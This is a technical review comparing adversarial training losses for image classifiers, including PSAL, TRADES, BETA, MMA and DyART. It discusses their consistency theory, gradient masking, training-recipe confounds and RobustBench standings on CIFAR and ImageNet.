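The guarantee becomes simpler if every image has one certain label. The lowest value of the ψ loss at each image is then zero, and after cancellation all that remains is

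$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) \;\le\; R_{\mathrm{PSAL}}(f)$$

This only means that PSAL's loss is an upper bound on robust error. The cross-entropy in standard AT is also an upper bound when the logarithm has base 2. For images with unambiguous labels, PSAL's guarantee is therefore no stronger in kind than standard AT's.

PSAL with its logistic φ also fails on Frank and Niles-Weed's coin-toss example. As n grows, the clean term approaches φ(0), its lowest possible average for a convex φ, and the penalty, which is at most 2ν/n, approaches zero. The loss therefore approaches its minimum while the robust error stays at 1, and the same happens if the penalty is squared. This means the version of PSAL used in the experiments is not consistent over all classifiers.

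Awasthi, Mao and colleagues construct one separable and one non-separable dataset and prove that, on both, TRADES leads to the wrong linear classifier at any weight, while their two-class smooth loss leads to the right one. But these proofs use a ramp loss with ρ chosen to suit the dataset, while the experiments use convex functions. The results also don't extend to every dataset, since no continuous loss is consistent for linear classifiers without assumptions about the data.

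### PSAL against TRADES

The experiments followed Gowal and colleagues' strong TRADES recipe, including weight averaging and early stopping, and used the same architecture for both losses. The attack budget was 8/255. The table gives the mean accuracy over three runs in per cent, with TRADES first in each pair. PGD-40 is a 40-step attack on the margin:

| Dataset and network | Clean | PGD-40 | AutoAttack |
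|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33 / 86.07 | 55.92 / 57.12 | 55.19 / 55.66 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21 / 86.71 | 57.54 / 58.68 | 56.70 / 57.13 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34 / 86.63 | 57.90 / 59.01 | 57.05 / 57.46 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56 / 62.25 | 31.39 / 34.11 | 29.93 / 30.63 |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03 / 94.31 | 61.01 / 63.12 | 57.84 / 58.08 |

PSAL has higher clean accuracy in every row, by 1.3 to 1.7 points. Its robust accuracy is also higher, so the gain in clean accuracy didn't come from a loss of robustness.

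PSAL's gains in robust accuracy are much smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD-40. They fall from 1.1–1.2 points to 0.4–0.5 on CIFAR-10, and from 2.7 to 0.7 on CIFAR-100. On SVHN the gain falls from 2.1 points to 0.24, which is about the size of the variation between runs. MART shows a similar but stronger pattern. Some of PSAL's advantage depends on the attack, and the checkpoints were also chosen using PGD-40. The AutoAttack gains on CIFAR-10 are small but probably real, because they appear with all three networks and the standard deviations are only 0.12 to 0.23 points.

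### Does consistency explain the gains?

Consistency theory assumes that the learner gets close to the lowest average loss over the whole data distribution. Deep networks train on a finite set of images, and they can become less robust on new images as the training loss falls, an effect called robust overfitting. The PSAL experiments used early stopping for this reason. Reducing the surrogate loss further at that stage would not have helped, whatever its minimiser.

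The theoretical objection to cross-entropy is also weaker when the data are separable. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues defend the assumption of zero achievable robust error by noting that networks can reach 100% robust accuracy when they train on the training and test images together. This shows that a network can fit those images, but not that any network could achieve zero robust error on the whole distribution. If the assumption holds, the logistic loss is also consistent by Meunier and colleagues' theorem, provided the learner can choose any classifier. The theoretical case for PSAL over cross-entropy then depends on the limits of what a deep network can represent, which are probably much looser than those of a linear model.

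The linear counterexample doesn't transfer directly to deep networks either. When a linear model's weight vector has length 1, an input's score equals its distance from the decision boundary, so an attacker can reach the boundary from an input whose score is near zero. A deep network can multiply all its scores by ten without moving the boundary, so its scores alone don't show which images are vulnerable. A convex loss that favours small scores on ambiguous images therefore doesn't necessarily bring the boundary closer to them.

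PSAL's gains more likely come from the form of its penalty. IKL has no consistency theorem but also penalises changes in score gaps, and its gain over KL on CIFAR-10 was about as large as PSAL's over TRADES, although the IKL comparison used generated images. PSAL differs from TRADES in both its classification term and its penalty, so the results can't show which one matters. A direct test of the theory would keep PSAL's penalty fixed and compare a convex φ with a shifted sigmoid or ramp in the classification term.

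## The case for giving attacker and learner different objectives

The learner trains only on the perturbations the attack finds, so adversarial training depends partly on what the attacker maximises. In standard AT, the attacker and the learner both use cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues argue that cross-entropy suits the learner but not the attacker.

### Why raising cross-entropy may not cause an error

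Every wrong prediction has a cross-entropy of at least 0.693, but a correct prediction can also have a high cross-entropy. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy may therefore choose an image that the network still classifies correctly, even though another perturbation would have caused a misclassification.

Robey and colleagues show this with two predictions, which for ten classes could be:

| Attacked prediction | Correct? | Cross-entropy |
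|---|---|---|
| 0.11 for the true class, 0.09 for one wrong class, 0.10 for each of the others | yes | 2.21 |
| 0.49 for the true class, 0.51 for one wrong class, 0 for the others | no | 0.71 |

An attacker who can reach both and maximises cross-entropy picks the first and misses the error.

With ten classes, cross-entropy can mislead the attacker only when the model gives the true class a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. The prediction must be wrong below 0.1, because the other nine classes share more than 0.9 and at least one of them gets more than 0.1, and it must be right above 0.5. The range widens as the number of classes grows, and with two classes it disappears.

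Robey and colleagues also give an example with an actual classifier. It is linear, and its three scores at the input (x₁, x₂) are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The unaltered input is (0, −1), where the scores are (1, 0, 0) and the first class is the true one. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8:

| Attacker maximises | Best perturbation | Scores | Correct? | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
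| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | yes | 0.970 |
| Highest wrong score minus true score | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | no | 0.920 |

Here, raising the score of one wrong class lowers the score of the other by the same amount. Cross-entropy depends on both scores, so the attacker gains little from favouring one wrong class and uses the whole budget to lower the true class's score.

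Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, relate cross-entropy to a smoothed score gap:

$$s(x) = \log\sum_{j\neq y} e^{f_\theta(x)_j} - f_\theta(x)_y$$

Cross-entropy equals ln(1 + e^s), where s is the smoothed gap, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy also maximises s. The smoothed gap exceeds the true gap (the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score) by at most ln(K − 1) for K classes, or 2.2 for ten. In the linear example, the first perturbation has the larger smoothed gap (0.49 against 0.41) but the smaller true gap (−0.20 against 0.13). The two measures agree more closely when the scores are further apart. Multiplying all the linear classifier's scores by ten would let the cross-entropy attack find the error.

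### BETA

Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise the true gap, while the learner keeps cross-entropy:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y\big), \qquad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\max_{j\neq y}\,\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j - f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big]$$

If the largest gap is positive, δ* causes an error, and if it is negative, no allowed perturbation does. A perfect maximiser of the gap therefore finds an error whenever one exists. Robey and colleagues call the formulation non-zero-sum because the attacker no longer maximises the quantity that the learner minimises.

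The wrong class with the highest score can change during the attack, which makes the inner maximum non-smooth. The best targeted attack (BETA) avoids this by attacking each wrong class separately. For one training image, it runs as follows:

1. Start a separate perturbation for each wrong class.
2. Take gradient steps on each perturbation to raise that class's score minus the true class's score, and clip the result to the allowed box and the valid pixel range after every step.
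3. Compare the final gaps and keep the perturbation with the largest one.
4. Train the network on that perturbed image with cross-entropy.

Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, so a ten-step BETA attack needs 90 gradient computations per image, compared with 10 for ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-100 it would need 990.

Robey and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that training on cross-entropy attacks doesn't guarantee any improvement in robustness. With a perfect attacker, standard AT also minimises an upper bound on the robust error, though a looser one than BETA's. The bound holds because the highest cross-entropy in the box is at least as large as the cross-entropy at BETA's δ*, which is itself an upper bound on the worst-case error (with base-2 logarithms). In the linear example, the cross-entropy attack misses the error, but the learner's loss is still 0.970, well above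 0.693. With a real network, either attack may miss its maximum, so neither method can guarantee its bound.

### BETA's results

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using ten-step attacks for the baselines. In each pair below, the first accuracy is for the checkpoint that early stopping selected and the second is for the last checkpoint. APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adapts its step size.

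| Training | Clean | PGD-40 | BETA, 10 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 83.71 / 83.21 | 45.91 / 39.45 | 43.64 / 40.21 | 44.36 / 42.62 |
| TRADES | 81.64 / 81.42 | 47.76 / 42.92 | 44.31 / 40.97 | 43.34 / 41.33 |
| MART | 78.80 / 77.20 | 48.41 / 41.55 | 44.81 / 41.22 | 45.00 / 42.90 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02 / 86.67 | 43.94 / 42.56 | 42.62 / 42.61 | 41.44 / 41.02 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 / 85.30 | 45.22 / 45.00 | 44.54 / 44.36 | 44.32 / 44.12 |
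| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 / 81.72 | 49.20 / 48.70 | 46.91 / 45.90 | 45.27 / 45.25 |

BETA shows almost no robust overfitting. Under PGD-40, standard AT loses 6.5 points of robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints, while ten-step BETA loses 0.2. Under APGD, the losses are 1.7 and 0.2 points. It is hard to tell how much overfitting BETA prevents, because the last standard AT checkpoint does better against APGD than against PGD-40, even though APGD should be the stronger attack.

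Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong surrogate for the attacker. But robust overfitting is a growing gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images, and their argument about cross-entropy applies equally to both. BETA also searches for errors in nine directions per image, so the improvement could come from a more thorough attack. Training with nine cross-entropy attacks per image, each from a different random start, would help distinguish the two explanations.

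Early stopping removes most of BETA's advantage in robustness. Ten-step BETA and standard AT are then equally robust under APGD, though BETA's clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher. Twenty-step BETA is 0.9 points more robust than standard AT, but it uses 180 gradient computations per image instead of 10.

Robey and colleagues also tested BETA as an attack on nine published models. With 30 steps, its estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times faster on average. However, the part of AutoAttack that targets one wrong class at a time gave equal or slightly lower accuracies on all nine models when it also had 30 steps. These results support attacking each class separately, but they show no visible advantage for BETA's particular objective. Other groups had trained all nine models, and Robey and colleagues don't report AutoAttack results for networks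 trained with BETA.

### Other pairings of attacker and learner

Gowal and colleagues had already tested different combinations of attacker and learner in 2020. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 using the learner's loss from either standard AT or TRADES, and paired each loss with three attackers. The first attacker maximised cross-entropy, and the second maximised the KL divergence from the clean prediction. The third, the margin attacker, maximised the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score.

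They measured robust accuracy with PGD-40 on the margin and with a stronger set of attacks. The stronger set combined AutoAttack's two kinds of PGD with MultiTargeted, which attacks the wrong classes one at a time. The last column is for networks that also trained on 500,000 additional images, which a separate classifier had labelled:

| Learner | Attacker | Clean | PGD-40 | Stronger attacks | Stronger attacks, extra images |
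|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | cross-entropy | 84.85 | 53.87 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| Standard AT | KL | 88.21 | 50.67 | 48.53 | 56.89 |
| Standard AT | margin | 85.12 | 54.72 | 48.79 | 55.18 |
| TRADES | cross-entropy | 83.01 | 54.19 | 52.76 | 58.98 |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74 | 53.85 | 51.91 | 59.45 |
| TRADES | margin | 81.60 | 54.47 | 51.28 | 57.82 |

The margin attacker is the closest to what Robey and colleagues recommend, and it gives the best result for both learners under PGD-40. Under the stronger attacks, it falls behind the cross-entropy attacker by two points with standard AT and 1.5 points with TRADES. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking. With standard AT, the drop from PGD-40 to the stronger attacks is 5.9 points for the margin attacker and 3.1 for the cross-entropy attacker. With extra images, the margin attacker's drop grows to 6.4 points. TRADES reduces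 the margin attacker's drop to 3.2 points without extra images and 3.6 with them.

Giving the attacker and learner different objectives can still help. Without extra images, the most robust network in the grid combines the TRADES learner with a cross-entropy attacker, which beats the usual KL attacker by 0.85 points. Gowal and colleagues trained two networks per setting and kept the one with the higher validation accuracy. Ten repeats of the standard AT baseline had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so this advantage is probably real. With extra images, however, the KL attacker is 0.47 points better.

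Pairing standard AT with the KL attacker raised clean accuracy by more than three points and lowered robust accuracy by more than two. This may be because the KL attacker does not use the label. If the network already misclassifies an image, the attacker can move the image towards the correct class by moving it away from the current prediction. The learner then trains on an easier image than a cross-entropy attacker would have produced.

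### Does attacking each class separately prevent masking?

Gowal and colleagues' margin attacker and BETA have the same ideal solution but search for it differently. The margin attacker follows whichever wrong class has the highest score, so it can keep following a class whose score never exceeds the true class's. Suppose the attacker can shift an input by any t between −1 and 1. The true class always scores 1, wrong class A scores 0.5 + 0.3t, and wrong class B scores 0.2 − t. Starting at t = 0, where A scores higher than B, the margin attacker moves to t = 1, where A reaches only 0.8. BETA also attacks B separately and finds the error at t = −1, where B scores 1.2.

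A network trained against an attacker that misses such errors can appear robust to that attacker while the errors remain. BETA should prevent this. It searches class by class, as does MultiTargeted, one of the stronger attacks that exposed the problem in Gowal and colleagues' networks. This similarity makes BETA a plausible remedy, though the published accuracies don't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from MultiTargeted and how much from the two kinds of PGD.

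BETA would not prevent the imbalanced gradients that Ma and colleagues described, because those arise within a single score gap.

Robey and colleagues' own results are mixed. Changing the attack from PGD-40 to APGD lowers accuracy by 0.9 points for the network trained with ten-step BETA and by 1.6 points for standard AT. For twenty-step BETA the drop is 3.9 points, and its lead over standard AT shrinks from 3.3 points to 0.9. The networks trained with BETA are also more accurate under the ten-step BETA attack than under APGD, while the opposite is true for standard AT. The BETA networks may have partly adapted to the attack used in training, though some of the difference could come from how many steps each attack takes. BETA seems to avoid the worst masking in Gowal and colleagues' grid, but this remains uncertain without AutoAttack results for networks trained with BETA.

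### MMA training

BETA still gives the attacker the same budget for every image. In max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, the attacker instead looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the learner tries to make that perturbation larger. The size of the smallest successful perturbation is the input-space margin d(x), which is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. Ding and colleagues start from the objective

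$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{correct}} \max\{0,\, d_{\max} - d(x)\} \;+\; \beta\sum_{\text{misclassified}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

The first sum increases the input-space margin of each correctly classified image until the margin reaches a threshold d_max. The second sum trains on misclassified images without attacking them.

The distance d(x) from an image to the decision boundary is difficult to optimise because it is the result of a search that depends on the network's weights. Ding and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the gradient of d(x) is proportional to the gradient of the loss at the nearest boundary point. Lowering the loss there makes the network classify that point correctly, which pushes the boundary further from the image.

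MMA approximates the nearest boundary point by running PGD and then scaling the resulting perturbation until the smoothed gap s is zero. At that point the true class has probability one half, so the cross-entropy is 0.693. The smoothed gap reaches zero no later than the true gap, so the perturbation's length is a lower bound on the input-space margin. MMA then trains with cross-entropy at the point it found.

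In early tests, this objective made the loss so flat around each image that the boundary was hard to find with PGD. Ding and colleagues therefore added cross-entropy on clean images, weighting it one third and the MMA loss two thirds.

Their theory also explains how a fixed budget can fail. If ε is smaller than an image's input-space margin, adversarial training on the score gap increases a lower bound on that margin. If ε is larger, it increases only an upper bound, and the margin itself may shrink. Starting with a small ε and increasing it gradually should therefore help when the final budget is large. With a budget of 24/255 from the start, standard AT classified only 10.9% of clean images correctly, about the same as guessing. When the budget grew over the first 50 epochs, clean accuracy was 58.4%, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 41.1%.

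Ding and colleagues also measured how far 500 training images were from the decision boundary, using Euclidean perturbations. After standard AT with a budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images were within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a threshold of 3. This supports their claim that a fixed budget leaves many hard images close to the boundary.

The CIFAR-10 comparison below uses attacks of several sizes. The training budgets, thresholds and attack sizes are all in units of 1/255:

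| Training | Clean | Attack of 4 | Attack of 8 | Attack of 12 | Attack of 16 | Attack of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT, ε = 8 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 | 1.56 |
| Standard AT, ε = 16 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 33.64 | 22.73 | 7.01 |
| MMA, d_max = 12 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 24.07 | 11.45 | 1.43 |
| MMA, d_max = 32 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 31.49 | 18.91 | 4.77 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 33.04 | 18.23 | 3.57 |

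MMA is less sensitive to its threshold than standard AT is to its budget. Raising d_max from 12 to 32 lowers clean accuracy by about four points, while raising ε from 8 to 16 lowers it by sixteen. MMA with the larger threshold has similar clean accuracy to standard AT at ε = 8 and does better against the larger attacks. At the usual budget of 8/255, however, it is only 0.7 points ahead of standard AT and almost six points behind TRADES.

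In this comparison, Ding and colleagues attacked each network with PGD, both directly and by transferring attacks from other networks. They also ran a gradient-free attack on 100 images, and it found no errors that PGD had missed. MMA still did poorly under AutoAttack in Wang and Liu's later list, perhaps partly because of the choice of threshold, since a small threshold favours clean accuracy over robustness.

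### DyART

MMA treats every image below the threshold alike, whether it almost touches the boundary or lies just inside the threshold. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that training should give priority to the images closest to the boundary. They measured how a training step moves the boundary relative to each image. Let φ be the true class's score minus the highest wrong score, x̂ the nearest boundary point and R the distance to it. For perturbations with a limit on the largest single change, the gradient of the distance is

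$$\nabla_\theta R = \frac{\nabla_\theta\,\phi(\hat{x})}{\|\nabla_x\,\phi(\hat{x})\|_1}$$

Multiplying this gradient by the change in the weights gives the speed at which the boundary moves away from the image. A negative speed means the boundary is getting closer.

Xu and colleagues computed these speeds for one standard AT step on a batch of CIFAR-10 images in each of two networks, one that had begun with ordinary training and one that had begun with adversarial training. Among the correctly classified images within 8/255 of the decision boundary, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though both steps trained on those images. A single step can't show whether the boundary keeps moving closer to the same images throughout training, but it shows that standard AT can reduce the distances it is supposed to increase.

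Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), adds a loss on the distance itself:

$$h(R) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R} \;\text{ if } R < r_0, \qquad h(R)=0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

The slope of h is −e^(−αR), so images closer to the boundary get more weight. With the published settings of α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, however, the weight falls only from 1 on the boundary to 0.91 at a distance of 8/255 and 0.83 just inside the cutoff. Most of the prioritisation therefore comes from the cutoff itself, which MMA also has.

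FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, can find the nearest boundary point but would be too slow for training, so DyART uses a smoothed boundary whose nearest point takes less computation to find. Xu and colleagues report better robustness than earlier defences at several attack budgets on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes.

### Simple and complex margin methods

*Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) tests which parts of DyART matter. It starts from a simpler loss by Elsayed and colleagues, which estimates the distance to the boundary without searching for the boundary. The estimate divides the gap between two scores by how steeply that gap changes at the clean image. To save computation, training treats this steepness as a constant.

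Brooks and colleagues changed parts of this loss and compared the results with full DyART. They used VGG-16, an older and smaller network than those in most of this literature, and left out the weight averaging and ten million generated images used in the original DyART experiments. The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracies of the version of each method that did best under AutoAttack's PGD on cross-entropy (APGD-CE). Here λ is the weight of the distance loss, and "warm-up" means a period of ordinary training beforehand:

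| Method | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With warm-up | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With warm-up and exponential loss, λ = 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| With warm-up and exponential loss, λ = 1000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| With FAB distances | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| With FAB distances and smoothed boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
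| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

The simple loss with λ = 1000 beats DyART by almost 16 points under APGD-CE, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to nearly zero, an extreme case of gradient masking. Brooks and colleagues conclude from the APGD-CE results that warm-up and the exponential loss both improve robustness, but neither produces meaningful robustness under AutoAttack. Even under APGD-CE, the exponential loss helps only when λ rises from 25 to 1000, and they never tried the original loss with a weight above 25.

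DyART keeps 33.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, though its clean accuracy is more than ten points lower than that of any other method in the table. The study has no standard AT baseline, so it can't show whether DyART's extra complexity is worthwhile.

Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART's advantage comes from its more accurate gradient of the distance. The formulas suggest a possible reason. The simple loss treats the steepness as constant during each step, so scaling up all the scores looks like progress even though it doesn't move the decision boundary. Larger scores also mask the cross-entropy gradient, which could explain why APGD-CE fails while AutoAttack's other attacks succeed. The exact gradient doesn't favor scaling up the scores in this way, because it measures the gap at a boundary point, where the gap stays zero however much the scores grow.

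## Do the gains survive strong attacks and equal training conditions?

The newer losses that held up under AutoAttack beat TRADES or standard AT by less than two points, and often by less than one. Gains that small could easily come from something other than the loss, because many papers compare their results with figures copied from earlier work that used a different network, learning-rate schedule, batch size or other settings.

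Rice and colleagues made this objection in 2020, claiming that standard AT with early stopping is as robust as TRADES and the other leading methods of the time. Their evidence was indirect, because they compared their own networks with a published TRADES figure under PGD-20. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) also points out that early stopping can't be the whole explanation. The TRADES code already stopped early, and Rice and colleagues' standard AT was much more robust than Mądry and colleagues' even without early stopping.

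### One recipe, three losses

Gowal and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in 2020. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with standard AT, TRADES and MART, and kept the rest of the recipe the same: 200 epochs, ten attack steps of 2/255 and the same learning-rate schedule. They selected each checkpoint by its accuracy under PGD-40 on 1,024 held-out images, then attacked it with AutoAttack's two kinds of PGD and MultiTargeted. On two published models, this combination came within 0.06 points of the full AutoAttack. The last two columns are for training with 500,000 additional images:

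| Loss | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| TRADES | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |
| MART | 80.51 | 51.93 | 90.45 | 58.25 |

The standard AT row summarises ten runs of that baseline, with a standard deviation in robust accuracy of 0.23 points without extra images and 0.25 with them. Each of the other rows shows the better of two runs, which slightly inflates the results for TRADES and MART. This selection would add about 0.13 points on average if the held-out images always identified the more robust network.

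That is too little to explain TRADES's lead of 1.1 points over standard AT, which is almost five standard deviations. This comparison assumes that TRADES varies between runs about as much as standard AT does, and two runs are too few to establish that. The lead is about the same with extra images. On this evidence, Rice and colleagues' claim is slightly too strong, as Gowal and colleagues say.

MART does worse. Without extra images, it is as robust as TRADES but has lower clean accuracy. With extra images, it is 1.2 points less robust than TRADES and no better than standard AT. MART's original paper, which relied on weaker attacks, reported a lead over TRADES that does not hold here.

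The methods were trained with the same recipe but different attacks. In the grid of attackers and learners from the previous section, TRADES with standard AT's cross-entropy attacker reached 52.76%, or 58.98% with extra images. Changing only the learner's objective from standard AT to TRADES therefore added 2.0 points without extra images and 0.6 with them.

### What other changes are worth

The same study also changed other parts of the standard AT baseline. The table shows the effect of each change on robust accuracy, in points, next to the effect of changing the loss:

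| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES instead of standard AT | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| MART instead of standard AT | +1.13 | −0.16 |
| Training budget of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 | +1.01 | +0.36 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| SiLU activation instead of ReLU | +0.80 | +1.13 |

SiLU and ReLU are functions a network applies to each layer's output, and SiLU is smoother. Gowal and colleagues note that weight averaging makes the exact timing of early stopping matter less, because the averaged network stays near its peak robustness for about 25 epochs.

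Of the training settings compared, the perturbation budget most weakens the case for TRADES. Without extra images, standard AT trained against perturbations of up to 9.6/255 reaches 51.81% robust accuracy against the usual 8/255 attack, 0.1 points below TRADES, and 83.60% clean accuracy, 0.9 points above. Changing one number in standard AT therefore gives about the same result as using the TRADES loss. With extra images, the larger budget recovers only about a third of TRADES's lead. Gowal and colleagues also mention that TRADES didn't gain in the same way from a larger budget, though they give no figures.

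Network size and data matter more than anything in the table. Standard AT reached 52.91% on the larger WRN-34-20, two points above its result on the WRN-28-10. The 500,000 extra images added 7.6 points, though the batch size and the number of training steps changed too. Robust accuracy rose by 0.7 points when Gowal and colleagues used a different classifier to select and label a new set of the same size from the same source. Giving the extra images 70% of each batch instead of half added 0.95 points.

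Finally, they combined TRADES with weight averaging, SiLU and a WRN-70-16, which has about seven times as many parameters as the WRN-28-10. Robust accuracy without extra images rose to 57.14%, 5.2 points above their TRADES baseline. With extra images, the smaller WRN-28-10 reached 62.76% using their improved recipe, 3.3 points above a network of the same size trained with the same loss.

The effects of these changes depend on the setting, which complicates any claim about a loss. Gowal and colleagues found that label smoothing brought no improvement when they trained with extra images, but Pang and colleagues found that it added 0.7 to 0.8 points under AutoAttack without extra images. That gain is about as large as ARoW's lead over TRADES, and ARoW uses label smoothing. A loss may likewise help more or less under a different training recipe.

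### Weight decay and batch normalisation

Pang and colleagues compared the training settings of 21 adversarial training methods. The methods used 30 to 300 epochs, batch sizes from 32 to 256, and three values of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step to reduce overfitting.

Weight decay looks like a minor detail, but it had the largest effect of any setting they varied on a WRN-34-10 with standard AT:

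| Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Raising weight decay from the lowest value to the highest adds 5.8 points of robust accuracy and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. With a small weight decay, the network learns faster but is more prone to robust overfitting. Overfitting doesn't explain the whole effect, because the highest value still gave the best robustness when the learning rate dropped early enough to avoid it.

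This seems to conflict with Rice and colleagues' finding that weight penalties did no better than early stopping. But they tested the penalties as a replacement for early stopping, whereas Pang and colleagues used both. Rice and colleagues also tried penalty strengths a factor of ten apart, a spacing too coarse to show the difference between 0.0002 and 0.0005.

The original TRADES model, also a WRN-34-10, used a weight decay of 0.0002 and has 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its apparent gain over standard AT depends on how standard AT was trained. The gain is 4.4 points when standard AT uses the same weight decay and 0.9 points when it uses 0.0005. If standard AT also gets label smoothing and a smooth activation function, it reaches 53.01%, and the gain nearly disappears. None of these differences isolates the effect of the loss, since TRADES might also improve with the better settings.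 Pang and colleagues did retrain TRADES with tuned settings and reported the best AutoAttack result at the time among models trained without extra data.

The batch normalisation mode used during the training attack matters much less. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network by their mean and spread. During the attack, those statistics can come from the current batch ("train mode") or from running averages ("eval mode"). TRADES used eval mode, and Rice and colleagues used train mode. Across six architectures, switching from train to eval mode changed accuracy under AutoAttack by −0.34 to +0.24 points, with no consistent direction, and raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

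Pang and colleagues report a difference of about five points between the TRADES settings and Rice and colleagues' settings, but these settings differ in weight decay, in batch-normalisation mode and in whether the attack starts from Gaussian or uniform noise. Weight decay probably accounts for most of the difference, since raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.5 points by itself.

Their experiments also show why a comparison needs a strong attack even when the loss stays the same. One method takes fewer attack steps on some images early in training, so that the network trains on easier examples first. On a ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy by three to four points and lowered accuracy under PGD-10 by less than one point. But under AutoAttack, the same networks' accuracy fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points.

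All of these results come from CIFAR-10 without extra data, and Pang and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other datasets or losses. They add that poor settings can hide a real improvement as easily as create a false one.

### What the leaderboard can show

*RobustBench* is meant to identify the most successful ideas for training robust models. It standardizes the attack, which removes much of the inflation in measured robustness caused by weak attacks, but submitters choose how to train their models. Each entry records the architecture, the attack budget and whether training used additional data, but has no field for the loss.

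The table shows the top three models on each dataset in the benchmark's model list, as of May 2026. The attack budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. Three entries use MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training, and one uses MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. DM-AT, the baseline for IKL, uses diffusion-generated images. A dash means the entry doesn't list the loss.

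| Dataset | Entry | Network | Extra data | Loss | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling-law study, 2024 | WRN-94-16 | generated images | – | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | WRN-94-16 | as for the base network | no new training | 93.60 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling-law study, 2024 | WRN-82-8 | generated images | – | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | DM-AT | WRN-70-16 | generated images | KL, as in TRADES | 75.22 | 42.66 |
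| CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse | WRN-70-16 | as for the base network | no new training | 75.13 | 42.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | ResNet-152 and WRN-70-16 | as for the base networks | no new training | 83.08 | 41.80 |
| ImageNet | MIMIR | Swin-L | probably none | – | 78.62 | 59.68 |
| ImageNet | Benchmarking study, 2023 | Swin-L | probably none | – | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| ImageNet | MeanSparse | Swin-L | probably none | no new training | 78.80 | 58.92 |

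Swin-L is a large vision transformer. "Probably none" is inferred from *VanillaBench*, which counts 29 of the 30 ImageNet models as using no additional data. *VanillaBench* also reports that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these standings may be of little use for judging losses proposed since then.

Even the order at the top is uncertain. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, lists the three MeanSparse models at 75.28%, 44.78% and 62.12%, which would put them first on all three datasets. Their clean accuracies match those in the table, so they are evidently the same models. *RobustBench* gives priority to the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated, including with attacks designed for a specific model, and such an attack may explain its lower figures.

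The leading CIFAR-10 models owe much of their robustness to the scale of their training data. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report that the largest training run behind such models used 300 million different generated images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 itself. Their own network uses no adversarial training and has a higher robust accuracy than these models, at 76.6%, but it makes random choices each time it classifies an image. It therefore needs a different version of AutoAttack, and they caution against comparing its score directly with the leaderboard's.

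*RobustBench* rankings can mislead about a loss because the listed models were trained under different conditions. MART is listed at 56.29%, 3.2 points above TRADES at 53.08%, but the MART model was trained with extra images and the TRADES model wasn't. MART is also 3.2 points below another entry, at 59.53%, which used TRADES as a core component, the same WRN-28-10 architecture as MART, and extra images. Neither gap appears in the matched comparison by Gowal and colleagues.

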